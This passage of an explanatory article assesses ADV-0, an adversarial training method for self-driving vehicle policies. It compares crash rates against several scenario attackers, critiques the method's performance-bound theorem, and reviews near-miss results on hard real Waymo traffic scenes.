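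The benefit ranged from 0.3 to 8.7 percentage points, depending on the algorithm. A vehicle that crashes in about one scene in six is still a poor driver, even allowing for recorded cars that can't react to it. These experiments show that adversarial training can improve a weak driver. A vehicle that already rarely crashes has less room to improve, and the training could worsen its driving more.

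It isn't clear why ADV-0 succeeded here when the Stackelberg model didn't. Keeping attacks close to real traffic is one plausible reason. Another is ADV-0's schedule for how often the vehicle meets an attack, which may help the vehicle retain its ordinary driving skills. But the two projects used different simulators, vehicles and baselines.

### Unfamiliar attackers and real hard scenes

The same vehicles also faced attackers from other methods. SAGE trains a traffic model on ranked pairs, much as ADV-0 does, but was not used to train any of the vehicles. The rule-based attacker bends a car's path to intercept the ego vehicle. The table shows crash rates, again averaged over six learning algorithms.

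| Training | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Vehicles trained with ADV-0 handled CAT's attacks better than vehicles trained on those attacks did. They also handled rule-based attacks better than vehicles trained on the rule-based attacks. This is the best evidence here that retraining can teach a vehicle something more general than how to handle one adversary.

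The attackers are fairly similar, however. They all choose a path before the drive begins and follow it regardless of what the vehicle does, so none could wait to brake until the vehicle accelerated, as the lead car did in the highway test. A stricter test would freeze the retrained vehicle's driving policy and train a new, reactive adversary against it.

ADV-0 comes with a theorem about performance on real roads, where $J_{\text{real}}$ is the vehicle's expected reward there and $J_{\text{adv}}$ its reward under attack:

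$$J_{\text{real}}\;\ge\;J_{\text{adv}}-\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

$V_{\max}$ is the largest total reward possible, and $D$ is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacks and the original traffic model. The theorem assumes that this model matches real traffic. With the discount of 0.99 used in the experiments, the fraction is about 140. If $D$ is the divergence of 0.27 reported after two million steps, the formula subtracts about 73 times the largest possible reward, which leaves no useful guarantee. The theorem gives a reason to keep attacks close to normal traffic, but tests have to provide the evidence for safety.

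The most realistic of those tests used hard situations from real traffic. The researchers searched the Waymo data for scenes outside the training set with very short times to collision, tight crossings, hard braking or unusual movements. In the version where other cars could react, near misses occurred in 63.5% of scenes for vehicles trained with ADV-0, 83.0% for those trained with CAT and 89.5% for those trained only on recordings. ADV-0's vehicles spent 33.7% of the time in positions where only very hard braking could prevent a crash, compared with 69.7% for vehicles trained only on recordings.

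These are large differences on scenes that no adversary created. But the near-miss rate counts only close encounters that don't end in a collision, so a vehicle could lower it by crashing more often. The longer times to collision make that unlikely, but the published results don't include the crash rates needed to check.
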